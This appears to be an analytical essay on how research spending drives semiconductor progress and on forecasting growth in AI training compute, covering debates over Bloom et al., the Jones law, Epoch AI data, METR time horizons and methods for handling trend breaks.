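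Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show that the measured change in research productivity depends on the unit used to count ideas. By their count, chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Research productivity fell 18-fold if one idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if one idea adds a fixed number.

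This is a disagreement about β. With λ at 1, the productivity constant in the Jones law is

θ = g · A^β / I

β is 0 if an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, and 1 if it raises the count by a fixed number. At a β of 0.21, θ does not change. Whether the data show research getting harder, easier or neither therefore depends on β, which cannot be determined from the same data without a further assumption.

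In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors accept that ideas have no natural unit. They say they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain, and that linear growth from exponentially growing research would only strengthen their answer. This is a fair defence of the 18-fold figure as a description. It also means the figure is evidence against Kurzweil's law but not the Jones law, which already assumes that exponential growth gets harder to sustain.

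### Which research counts

A second group of objections concerns the research budgets, because large companies work on many things besides denser chips. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% by 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore made several estimates. The "narrow" ones weight each company's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. The "broad" ones count all research by chip companies and use patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM. Some versions also give half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that specialise in products such as memory chips.

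The last two columns of the table show what each estimate implies under the Jones law with λ = 1. After a freeze, the growth rate halves in 1/(β · g) years. Since β · g equals the past growth rate of research, the spending data give this halving time directly.

| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | β | Years for growth to halve after a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.068 | 0.19 | 15 |
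| Narrow | 8-fold | 0.048 | 0.14 | 21 |
| Narrow, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 0.056 | 0.16 | 18 |
| Broad, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 0.076 | 0.22 | 13 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 0.136 | 0.39 | 7 |

The Intel figure is an outlier because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The other estimates differ by a factor of three in the total rise, but the delay after a freeze varies only from 13 to 21 years. The choice of λ matters about as much. With a λ of 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues tried as an alternative, the main estimate gives 20 years.

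Guzey and colleagues argue that even the 8-fold figure is not robust. If half of semiconductor research now serves other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is only 4-fold. If the best engineers have also moved to software, and the typical chip researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, they estimate that each researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, which removes the rest of the increase. If older, more bureaucratic companies also make research twice as difficult, the original increase becomes a fall. They call this a hypothetical exercise and consider it implausible that the true number of researchers stayed constant.

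The first assumption, about how to measure research effort, is reasonable, although the factor of two is a guess. The assumption about talent is weaker, because less able researchers should earn less and so add less to a figure based on spending. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay hardly follows talent. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. The last assumption largely leaves the finding intact. If companies have become worse at turning research into chips, research productivity has still fallen, though because of the companies rather than a shortage of ideas.

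In their reply, Bloom and his co-authors question whether anyone believes that the worldwide effort behind Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005, and hardly anyone does. But if that effort rose 4-fold rather than 18-fold, the delay after a freeze would double to about 31 years.

### The industry's spending record

The averages hide changes in the pace of spending. Hutcheson (2005), in *The R&D Crisis*, warned the industry that its research budgets were growing too fast. Chip sales had grown by around 6% a year since 1995, while the combined research spending of chip makers and equipment suppliers was growing by 12%. At those rates, research spending would reach 40% of chip sales by 2020. Hutcheson concluded that either Moore's law would have to slow or research would have to become more efficient.

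His 12% a year is growth in plain dollars, or 0.113 in logarithms. It would match the 0.068 a year in Bloom and colleagues' data if graduate wages rose by about 4.5% a year.

The crisis did not take the form Hutcheson predicted. IC Insights put research spending at 14.6% of chip sales in 2019, close to the long-run average. This figure excludes equipment suppliers, but they would have had to spend another 25% of chip sales to reach Hutcheson's total, and in 2005 he expected them to spend less than the chip makers. Growth in research spending must therefore have slowed towards the growth rate of sales. IC Insights reports that research growth began to slow in the 1980s and that company mergers held budgets back further in the five years before 2020.

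Research spending has stayed near 15% of sales for decades, which suggests that budgets follow sales in the long run. In the short run, budgets vary less than sales. According to Semiconductor Digest, the chip market shrank by 12% in 2019 while research rose from 13.0% to 14.6% of sales, so research spending fell by only about 1%. If budgets follow sales in the long run, and better chips bring in more sales, then chip progress may itself raise research spending. This reverse causation is hard to rule out in any long regression of chip progress on research.

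### Faster chip generations in the 1990s

The clearest acceleration came in the mid-1990s. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, reports that chip makers had been introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. In 1992 SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, planned to shorten this interval. The industry's 1994 roadmap still assumed a three-year interval, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap planned for a two-year one.

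Hutcheson's list of chip generations provides a separate check. The smallest features on a chip shrank from 2,000 nanometres in 1982 to 600 in 1993 and 65 in 2005. The area needed for a component is proportional to the square of that length, so it halved every 3.2 years before 1993 and every 1.9 years afterwards. The acceleration looks much weaker if the break is placed in 1995, when features had reached 350 nanometres, because the halving times are then 2.6 and 2.1 years.

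Prices changed even more. Intel's processor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 47% a year from early 1993 to late 1995 and by 62% a year over the following four years. For memory chips the rate went from 12% to 64%. Flamm calculated how much of this the shorter cycle could explain:

cost per component = (processing cost per area · area per chip) / components per chip

In memory chips, each generation had four times as many components on 1.4 times the area, and the processing cost per unit of area stayed roughly constant, so the cost per component fell by 65% per generation. With three-year generations, that cost would fall by 30% a year, and components per dollar would grow at a rate of 0.35. With two-year generations, the figures would be 41% and 0.52. The observed growth rate was above 0.9. Flamm attributed the faster growth to temporary causes, such as stronger competition and swings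 in demand, and correctly expected the pace of the late 1990s not to last.

Spending growth does not seem to have caused the acceleration. According to Hutcheson, research spending per chip generation grew an average of 33% a year before the industry formed consortia and 12% a year afterwards. If progress sped up while spending growth slowed, the Jones law implies that θ rose, which is a change in the law of growth. Shared research is a plausible mechanism, because it reduces the duplication that lowers λ.

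The comparison does not prove that the consortia worked. Hutcheson's earlier average starts in the 1950s, when the industry was tiny and could easily grow by a third each year, and the slowdown in IC Insights' figures is also consistent with a maturing industry. Flamm himself doubts that SEMATECH deserves all the credit, because Korean and Taiwanese competitors were also pressuring American companies at the time. He also thinks announcing a faster timetable may have been enough to make suppliers follow it.

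### The end of clock-speed gains

Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* objects that transistor density is the wrong measure of progress, since users care about computing power. According to textbook data it cites, processor performance grew by 52% a year from 1984 to 2003, by 23% until about 2011, and by 9% from 2011 to 2014 (0.42, 0.21 and 0.09 in logarithms). The research spending needed to double computing power rose by about 18% a year. The objection therefore strengthens Bloom and colleagues' conclusion, as Soft Machines acknowledges.

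Soft Machines also raises the possibility that the slowdown came from spending. After adjusting Bloom and colleagues' budget data for general inflation, it finds that research spending grew exponentially until about 2000, levelled off, and rose again from 2010. Hutcheson's 12% growth shows no such plateau in the early 2000s, although he reported that a flat market was forcing equipment suppliers to cap their budgets.

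If the plateau is real, the Jones law gives a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose that research stopped growing in 2000, when performance was growing at 0.42 a year, and that β is 0.2.

| Period | Growth with no research lag | Growth with a three-year lag | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 2011–2014 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Flat budgets could account for roughly half to 70% of the first slowdown, or somewhat more with a wage deflator. The second slowdown is too large for flat budgets to explain, even if budgets never recovered. However, the estimate of the second slowdown uses only three years of data, and the β comes from density rather than performance.

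Part of the break has a more direct physical explanation. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, point to the end of Dennard scaling around 2004, after which heat kept engineers from raising clock speeds. Flat budgets should have slowed all kinds of progress gradually, but clock speeds stalled within a few years while transistor counts kept rising. This looks like a change in the law of growth for the speed of a single task.

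Coyle and Hampton used benchmark scores from 1998 to 2023 and found that improvement in single-task speed slowed after 2005, while total throughput across many tasks kept improving at roughly its old pace until about 2015. Engineers had begun to put several processing cores on each chip, which speeds up a program only when it can divide its work.

The plateau in spending can also be used to test the Jones law on density. The law predicts that ten years of flat budgets would have reduced growth in transistor counts from 0.35 to 0.21. If growth stayed at 0.35, as Bloom and colleagues assume, θ must have doubled. Rieber's figures for memory chips show a slowdown after 1998, so assuming constant growth may hide evidence that could be used to test the law.

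### Slower falls in computing cost since the mid-2010s

Coyle and Hampton also matched the benchmark scores to processor prices. Their model lets the growth rate change in 2005 and 2015. The table shows growth in performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, with their results converted into natural logarithms. Integer tests use whole numbers, and floating-point tests use numbers with fractions.

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
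|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, integer | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Many tasks, floating-point | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Single task, integer | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Single task, floating-point | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Graphics processors (from 2006) | – | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Average growth across the four processor measures fell from 0.45 to 0.21 after 2005, then by a smaller amount, to 0.03, after 2015. Both slowdowns were statistically significant on every processor measure except single-task integer speed. These estimates contradict the statement in the paper's abstract that the decline in computing costs has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier".

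Coyle and Hampton chose the two dates in advance, so their results do not need the stricter critical values required when searching the data for break dates. They picked 2005 because of Dennard scaling, and 2015 mainly to make the periods similar in length. The second slowdown may therefore have begun some years before or after 2015.

Research spending cannot explain much of the slowdown. IC Insights reports that it grew more slowly in these years but did not stop growing. Under the Jones law with a β of 0.2, even if research spending had stopped growing in 2015, average growth over the next seven years would have fallen only from 0.21 to 0.18. The actual average was 0.03, or 0.09 without the single-task floating-point measure, on which computing became more expensive. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the chip shortages after 2020 may have raised those prices. If so, part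 of the apparent change in the law of growth reflects higher prices rather than a change in what engineers could build.

The size of the slowdown also depends on how much computing had moved to graphics processors. Coyle and Hampton had no sales figures, so they tried several assumptions. If the graphics share was 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, combined price-performance grew at only 0.04 a year after 2015. With the same processors but a share growing by 30% a year, the rate was 0.19, only slightly below the 0.21 of the previous decade. The clear break found in central processors alone may therefore almost disappear when graphics processors are included in line with their growing share of purchases.

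### Calendar time or investment

A commenter in an online discussion of AI forecasts informally tested whether time or money better explains Moore's law by having an AI model plot chip progress up to 2010 against different variables. Yearly revenue plus investment fitted poorly. Cumulative investment fitted notably better, and calendar time slightly better still. Delaying investment by three years made no important difference. The commenter expected cumulative investment to do better after 2010, but only because companies invested less once Moore's law was failing.

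This is a forum comment, not a study, and a slightly better fit is weak evidence when both variables rise so smoothly. Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment should leave the trend straight if a very large one would break it. The same participant noted that, unexpectedly, each doubling of cumulative investment in the plot seemed to bring more doublings of performance in later years, whereas diminishing returns would produce the opposite. The participant suggested that some steps must happen in sequence however much money is available, and that better chips help engineers design their successors.

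The log-linear equation offers a simpler explanation. Dividing it by the growth rate of the stock gives

g / q = c + b / q

An experience curve measures this ratio. If some progress comes with time alone, so that b is positive, the ratio rises whenever the stock grows more slowly, even if both coefficients stay the same. The stock of chip investment probably grew more slowly, given the long slowdown in research growth, but starting the stock from zero would also produce this slowdown.

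Calendar time may also fit well because the industry planned by the calendar. Flamm describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling expectation: companies kept to the timetable because they believed their competitors would, and from the 1990s they wrote it into joint roadmaps. If an industry sets its pace first and then spends whatever that requires, progress will follow the calendar closely even if every step depends on spending. The steady trend up to 2010 is therefore poor evidence that chips would have kept improving at the same rate on a smaller budget.

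## Forecasting when spending may slow, with AI training compute as the case

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because developers kept spending more. Budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever, so the trend will slow at some point unless something else makes up for the slower growth in spending. A forecaster has to predict what happens then using data almost entirely from the years of fast growth.

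### What the growth consists of

Training compute is the product of the value of the chips in use, the performance that each dollar buys, the length of the training run, and utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Growth rates add, so

g(compute) = g(spending) + g(price-performance) + g(remainder)

The remainder covers run length and utilisation. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

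| Quantity | Yearly multiple | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 | 1.61 |
| Training cost | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Price-performance | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| Remainder | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The remainder is about zero even though runs have also become longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. This is probably because estimates of training cost usually include the time a run occupies the machines. A run that lasts 40% longer then costs 40% more, so the growth in length is already part of the 3.5. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 shows that the value of the machines in use at any one time grew 2.5 times a year.

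The split also depends on the cost series. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. With that figure, the remainder would be 1.4 times a year, about a fifth of all growth. Much of this difference may come from mixing periods, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance figure in 2023. An analyst should estimate every part over the same years.

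Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 by physical cause. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of runs by 1.53. On a log scale, these make up 27%, 41% and 33% of their combined growth. Utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had an estimate. Faster chips also cost more, so part of the 1.41 reflects higher spending rather than better price-performance.

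World purchases of AI chips show why the split is worth making. The spending column below is the sum of the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's sales data, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
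| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |

The growth rate of spending fell from 1.13 to 0.49 in one year. The growth rate of purchased performance fell only from 1.34 to 1.14, because buyers were also moving to a much better generation of chips. Someone who tracked only purchased performance would have missed most of the slowdown in spending.

### How long budgets could keep up

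The fast trend began around 2010 with the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before then and about every 6 months afterwards, so its growth rate rose from 0.42 to 1.39 a year. Epoch AI used these results in a projection the same year. The earlier rate was close to Moore's law, so better chips could support it on a nearly constant budget. Price-performance grew at about 0.40 a year, so the other 1.0 of the later rate had to come from higher spending and longer training runs.

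Carey (2018) had already pointed out that spending could not outgrow the economy at such a pace for many years. A simple formula gives the time left:

T = ln(S_max / S₀) / (s − y)

S₀ is the share of economic output spent on AI now, S_max is the largest share that investors would accept, s is the growth rate of AI spending, and y is the growth rate of the economy. If chips improve faster, a given compute trend needs a lower s, so the share takes longer to reach S_max.

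Epoch AI repeated Carey's analysis with newer data and gave each of three scenarios a weight.

| Progress in chips | Weight | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Fast trend ends around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 75% | 12 years | 2030 |
| Moderate | 20% | 7 years | 2034 |
| Fast | 5% | 4 years | 2040 |

The projection did not assume a sudden break. It blended the fast growth rate with the old one:

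g(t) = g_fast^w · g_slow^(1 − w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 · (R − 2022)²))

R is the date in the last column of the table. The weight w falls from 1 in 2022 to 0.61 at R. If R is 2030, growth has already fallen from 1.39 to about 1.28 by 2025.

The projected level was too low. The projection put the largest training run of 2025 at about 8 × 10^25 operations, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, which is six times the central figure and well above the bound. Growth of five times a year instead of four explains only a factor of two over three years. The rest probably comes from a starting level that was too low, or from Grok 4 lying above the trend.

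The scenario given most of the weight also looks too pessimistic about chips. At the current rate, the cost of computing falls tenfold in under six years, although that rate is estimated from only three years of data and largely reflects one change of product. All three end dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet say whether the timing is right.

### How much room is left in 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the world's capital spending on AI would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to almost 1% of the world's economic output and about 3% of America's. The largest cloud companies had been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that spending already took most of their operating profits.

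The formula for T converts this into dates. The table starts from 1% of world output and assumes that the economy grows by 5% a year in current dollars. If price-performance kept growing at its recent rate, spending would have to multiply by roughly 2.7 each year for compute to quadruple every year.

| Largest share of world output | Years left if spending grows 1.7 times a year | Years left if spending grows 2.7 times a year |
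|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 2.4 |

A forecaster needs only a rough estimate of the spending ceiling, because raising it from 2% to 10% of world output delays the forecast slowdown by at most three and a half years.

The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. If two developers start with 20% and their share grows by a third each year, they reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their growth has to fall to the industry's rate. Growth in training compute could therefore slow even if total investment did not.

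Longer runs will also stop contributing. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start earlier and train for longer, but must then use older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, the value of a run of length L is proportional to

L · exp(−g · L)

This is highest when the training run length L equals 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at 3 times a year and in hardware price-performance at 1.35 times a year, which makes g equal to 1.40 and the best run length 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then drop from 5 times a year to 3.6 times unless developers added chips faster. If the rate of progress in chips and algorithms later halved, the best run length would double to about 17 months, and lengthening runs again would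 give compute one more boost.

Current construction projects partly show how much will be spent over the next year or two, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In an earlier article, Epoch AI argued that growing lead times would slow the trend and forecast Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, so lead times can evidently shorten when enough money is available.

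### Five years with slower spending

Suppose spending growth slows to a factor of 1.2 a year while run length and utilisation stay constant. The last row of the table also assumes that price-performance growth falls, on the theory that it depends on spending.

| Spending | Price-performance | Compute per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | On trend | 5 times | About 3,100 times |
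| 1.2 times a year | 1.49 times a year | 1.79 times | About 18 times |
| 1.2 times a year | 1.25 times a year | 1.5 times | About 8 times |

Spending still grows by 20% a year in this example, several times faster than most economies, yet the five-year gain shrinks by a factor of about 170. Slower price-performance growth reduces the gain by another factor of 2.4.

A slowdown delays distant goals more than near ones. If growth drops from g₁ to g₂, the delay in reaching X times the level at the break is

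D = ln X · (1/g₂ − 1/g₁)

A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth, 7.9 years in the second row of the table and 11.4 years in the third. A tenfold increase takes half as long in each case.

Price-performance also depends on whether the buyer rents its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. For a customer who pays the market rent, that increase cancels most of a year's improvement in the chips. If demand slackened, rents might fall just as budgets stopped growing.

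### Whether chips would keep improving

The third row of the example is disputed. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. In the post's calculation, compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year while funding rises and 1.4 a year once funding stops rising, which assumes that chips keep improving at the old rate.

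One commenter objected that chip makers pay for research out of sales. If spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would stop growing too, and improvement might fall to almost nothing. The post's author replied that Moore's law had outlived many predictions about what would keep it going, so the trend was a better guide than any particular mechanism. Chip research also takes years to reach products, and the results of the present boom may arrive only in the 2030s. Another participant expected price-performance to keep growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year until 2045, mainly through denser transistors. The first commenter answered that exponentially rising research budgets had paid for the density as well, but conceded that phones and other products might fund enough of that research.

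Under the Jones law with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, research effort has to grow at only 0.08 a year to keep price-performance growing at 0.40. If research budgets rose with chip sales at 20% a year, price-performance would not slow. Even if research effort froze, price-performance would still improve 5.4-fold over five years instead of 7.3-fold, and training compute would grow about 13-fold. An immediate fall to 1.25 is therefore a pessimistic case, and a fall to almost nothing within a few years is hard to reconcile with the history of semiconductors.

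The objection is stronger if progress depends on accumulated purchases, as in Wright's law. The stock of AI chips has grown so fast that its growth rate could fall a lot. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats investment and price-performance as independent, and lists this as a limitation because heavy investment might speed up hardware research.

These growth estimates can be checked against another breakdown from the same forum discussion, which treats compute as the product of performance per unit of chip area, the area of chips that factories produce, the share used in one training run, and the length of the run. One participant estimated that the first three grow by 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 times a year, or 3.3 times together, close to the 3.55 calculated from spending and price-performance. After a slowdown, he expected 1.2 times from better chips and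 1.3 from more production, or about 1.56 together, compared with 1.54 from spending growth of 1.1 and price-performance growth of 1.4. When two such breakdowns disagree, one of them usually omits something, such as a change in profit margins.

### From slower compute to slower AI progress

Many forecasters care less about compute than about what AI systems can do with it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a link between the two. They use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

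Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A measures how much better algorithms make use of that compute, and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The second equation is the Jones law with experiments as the research effort, so A ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of E. Because compute grows so quickly, A gets close to that rate within months. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the time horizon grows at

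g(Y) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when A · C rises by 1%. Both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates in the data, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. In the five-year example, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to 19 months if spending slowed, and to 28 months if price-performance slowed as well.

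The projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on computing up to 2030. Growth in compute slows around 2028 in that forecast, and the projection extends the slower rate into later years. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the 80% goal because it is further away, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slow period.

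The result assumes that compute limits research, which rules out AI systems rapidly speeding up progress by improving their own software without more chips. Including human researchers in the calculation changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result also assumes that the split of compute between experiments and training stays the same. Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small part of research computing at three companies, so a developer could shift money into bigger final runs for a few years after its total budget stopped growing.

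Two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were used to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. One common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Letting γ decline accordingly raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, although thirty data points are barely enough to show such a decline.

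Their forecast also keeps price-performance growing at its past rate, so it would be too optimistic if chips improved more slowly on smaller budgets.

The obvious alternative is to extend the straight line in time and ignore compute. Time-only forecasts did almost as well as Wright's law in the earlier contests, but mostly for technologies whose production kept growing, so those results are weak evidence about what happens when a budget stalls. The data from 2019 to 2025 cannot show whether time or compute is the better predictor, because compute rose steadily over that period. A participant in another forum discussion generally trusts straight lines but made an exception for this one because it is noisy and short. They thought the trend was more likely to slow by 2027 than to speed up.

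Neither straight line fits all the evidence on AI capabilities. The best score on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step before answering came out. Among models without such reasoning, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Total research compute may have grown faster than training compute, but the simpler explanation is that a new method changed how much capability each unit of compute produced.

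### Spending scenarios and the chance of a break

A forecast that spans a possible break in the growth trend needs several spending paths, each with a reason why growth would stop. Epoch AI built three such paths for the largest computing cluster, starting from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Implied growth per year | Growth per year after 2030 |
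|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 1.6 times | None |
| Median | $200 billion | 2.3 times | 20% |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 3.2 times | 30% |

Epoch AI first set the ceilings at about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, then lowered both after adding up the power that all training runs together would need. It describes the median scenario as a continuation of the historical trend of about threefold growth a year, but that scenario's endpoints imply slower growth. Only the aggressive scenario matches the historical rate.

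The conservative scenario, a plateau at $30 billion in 2030, is already nearly out of date. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at $35 billion. The comparison is loose, because this figure includes buildings and power equipment and Anthropic need not use the whole site for one run. It still suggests that developers would have to leave existing machines idle or split them between runs for spending to level off at $30 billion.

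A forecaster can give each year a probability that a slowdown begins, rather than fixing its date. Suppose that compute grows fivefold each year before the slowdown and 1.79-fold each year after it, and that at the start of each year, a slowdown that hasn't yet begun has a 20% chance of beginning.

| Years of fast growth before the break | Probability | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 18 times |
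| 1 | 16% | 51 times |
| 2 | 13% | 140 times |
| 3 | 10% | 400 times |
| 4 | 8% | 1,100 times |
| 5 (no break) | 33% | 3,100 times |

The median gain is 400 times and the average is about 1,200 times. The most likely single result is no break, which gives a gain almost eight times the median. A forecaster who quotes only one of these numbers leaves out most of what they believe.

The yearly chance of a slowdown is a judgement, but the trend's history offers a starting point. The fast trend has lasted about 16 years without a slowdown, so Laplace's rule of succession, (breaks + 1) / (years + 2), gives a chance of 1/18, or 5.6%, for the next year. The rule does not account for spending approaching a limit, and the table of ceilings above suggests that the chance rises quickly towards the end of the decade. Recent data are too sparse to correct a bad estimate soon, because Epoch AI has little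 information about the training of closed models released after early 2025.

### Weighting rival laws

Each spending path has to pass through a law that says how price-performance responds. If several laws fit the past, the forecaster can keep them all and weight each one by

weight ∝ prior · exp(−BIC / 2)

If one law's BIC is 2 lower than another's, its weight relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7. The laws fit steady growth about equally well, so the weights stay close to the priors. Those priors should therefore draw on evidence from other technologies, where spending did slow down.

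How much the weights matter depends on the horizon. The table shows the improvement in price-performance under the three assumptions discussed above.

| Price-performance after spending slows | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.49 times a year | 7.3 times | 2,900 times |
| Follows the Jones law with research effort frozen | 5.4 times | 120 times |
| Drops at once to 1.25 times a year | 3.1 times | 87 times |

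The laws' forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 over five years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about spending, but by a factor of more than 30 over twenty years. Forecasters should therefore focus mainly on predicting budgets when the horizon is short, and on determining which law holds when it is long.

The forecaster combines them by simulation. Each run draws a spending scenario, a break date, a law and random noise to produce one path. After several thousand runs, the forecaster reports the median and a range. Averaging the predictions directly gives too much influence to the most optimistic law. With equal weights, the average of the last column is about 1,000 times, nearly all of it from the first row, although two of the three laws give 120 times or less.

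### Noise and the choice of estimation window

The random noise in each path can follow Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error variance, K² · (τ + τ²/m), where m is the number of past growth rates. If yearly shocks to price-performance have a standard deviation K of 0.15 and the horizon τ is five years, the 95% range extends a factor of 2.1 either side of the forecast with 20 past growth rates, and a factor of 2.9 with only three. The formula assumes that the trend stays the same, so a forecaster who uses it alone will give far too narrow a range when spending may slow.

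After a suspected break, the number of past years becomes a choice. Old data may describe a regime that has ended, while new data are few and noisy. Let δ be the change in the growth rate, σ the yearly noise, and n₁ and n₂ the number of yearly growth rates before and after the break. An average over all the data has a smaller expected squared error than an average over the new data alone if

δ² < σ² · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

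In the earlier example, growth fell from 0.35 to 0.25, with noise of 0.15 and 20 years of old data. Fitting all the data gives the better forecast for the first two years after the break, but from the third year on it is better to fit only the new data. A statistical test would need about 17 years to have an even chance of detecting this break, so a forecaster who waits for significance will use the wrong growth rate for well over a decade.

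A weighted average of the old and new rates does better than either. The best weight for the old rate is

(σ²/n₂) / (σ²/n₂ + σ²/n₁ + δ²)

Five years after the break in the example, the old regime gets a weight of 29%, compared with 80% in a plain average over all 25 years. The forecaster doesn't know δ, and estimating it from the same few years tends to exaggerate the change, because people usually suspect a break after an unusually bad run. Trying several values of δ is safer than trusting one estimate.

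Estimates of growth in the market for AI chips depend on which years are included. Epoch AI previously fitted growth of 3.3 times a year in available computing capacity since 2022. Its newer analysis of chip sales separates 2023, when the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold, from the period since 2024, when it grew 2.5 times a year. The two measures are not identical, but over five years the older rate compounds to about 390 times and the newer one to about 98 times. Sales in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and the H100 chip, which is a good reason to leave that year out. Signs of a further slowdown within the later period are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

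### Backtests with the data of the time

A forecaster can check the whole procedure by using only the data available at an earlier date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Epoch AI tested its method this way, forecasting the number of notable AI models above various levels of training compute. With data up to 2022, its forecast for 2024 was wrong by five models on average. With data up to 2019, before the first very large language models, the average error was 8.5 models. Both tests extended the average trend in compute and left out the part of the method that starts from investment, so they support trend extrapolation during a period of fast growth but do not test the spending scenarios.

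A fair backtest uses only what a forecaster could have known at the time, including when choosing break dates and growth laws. It leaves out later corrections to the data. It also leaves out actual future budgets, which would make a model look better than it could have been in practice. Corrections matter for AI databases because they fill in slowly, as some models qualify only after years of citations. Epoch AI's count of notable models with known training compute has fallen since 2021, and a copy of the database from a year earlier shows a similar fall that starts sooner. A forecaster who took the recent drop in the older copy at face value would have predicted a decline that disappeared once the missing entries were added.

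The test should score the range as well as the central forecast. If 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time, the forecaster has underestimated either the noise or the chance of a break. Since training compute has not yet gone through a long slowdown in spending, the procedure should also be tried on a technology that has. Supercomputers are a good candidate. A forecaster can fit data from the supercomputer list up to 2008, set a yearly chance that buyers will stop adding processors so quickly, and check whether the range includes the slower growth that followed.
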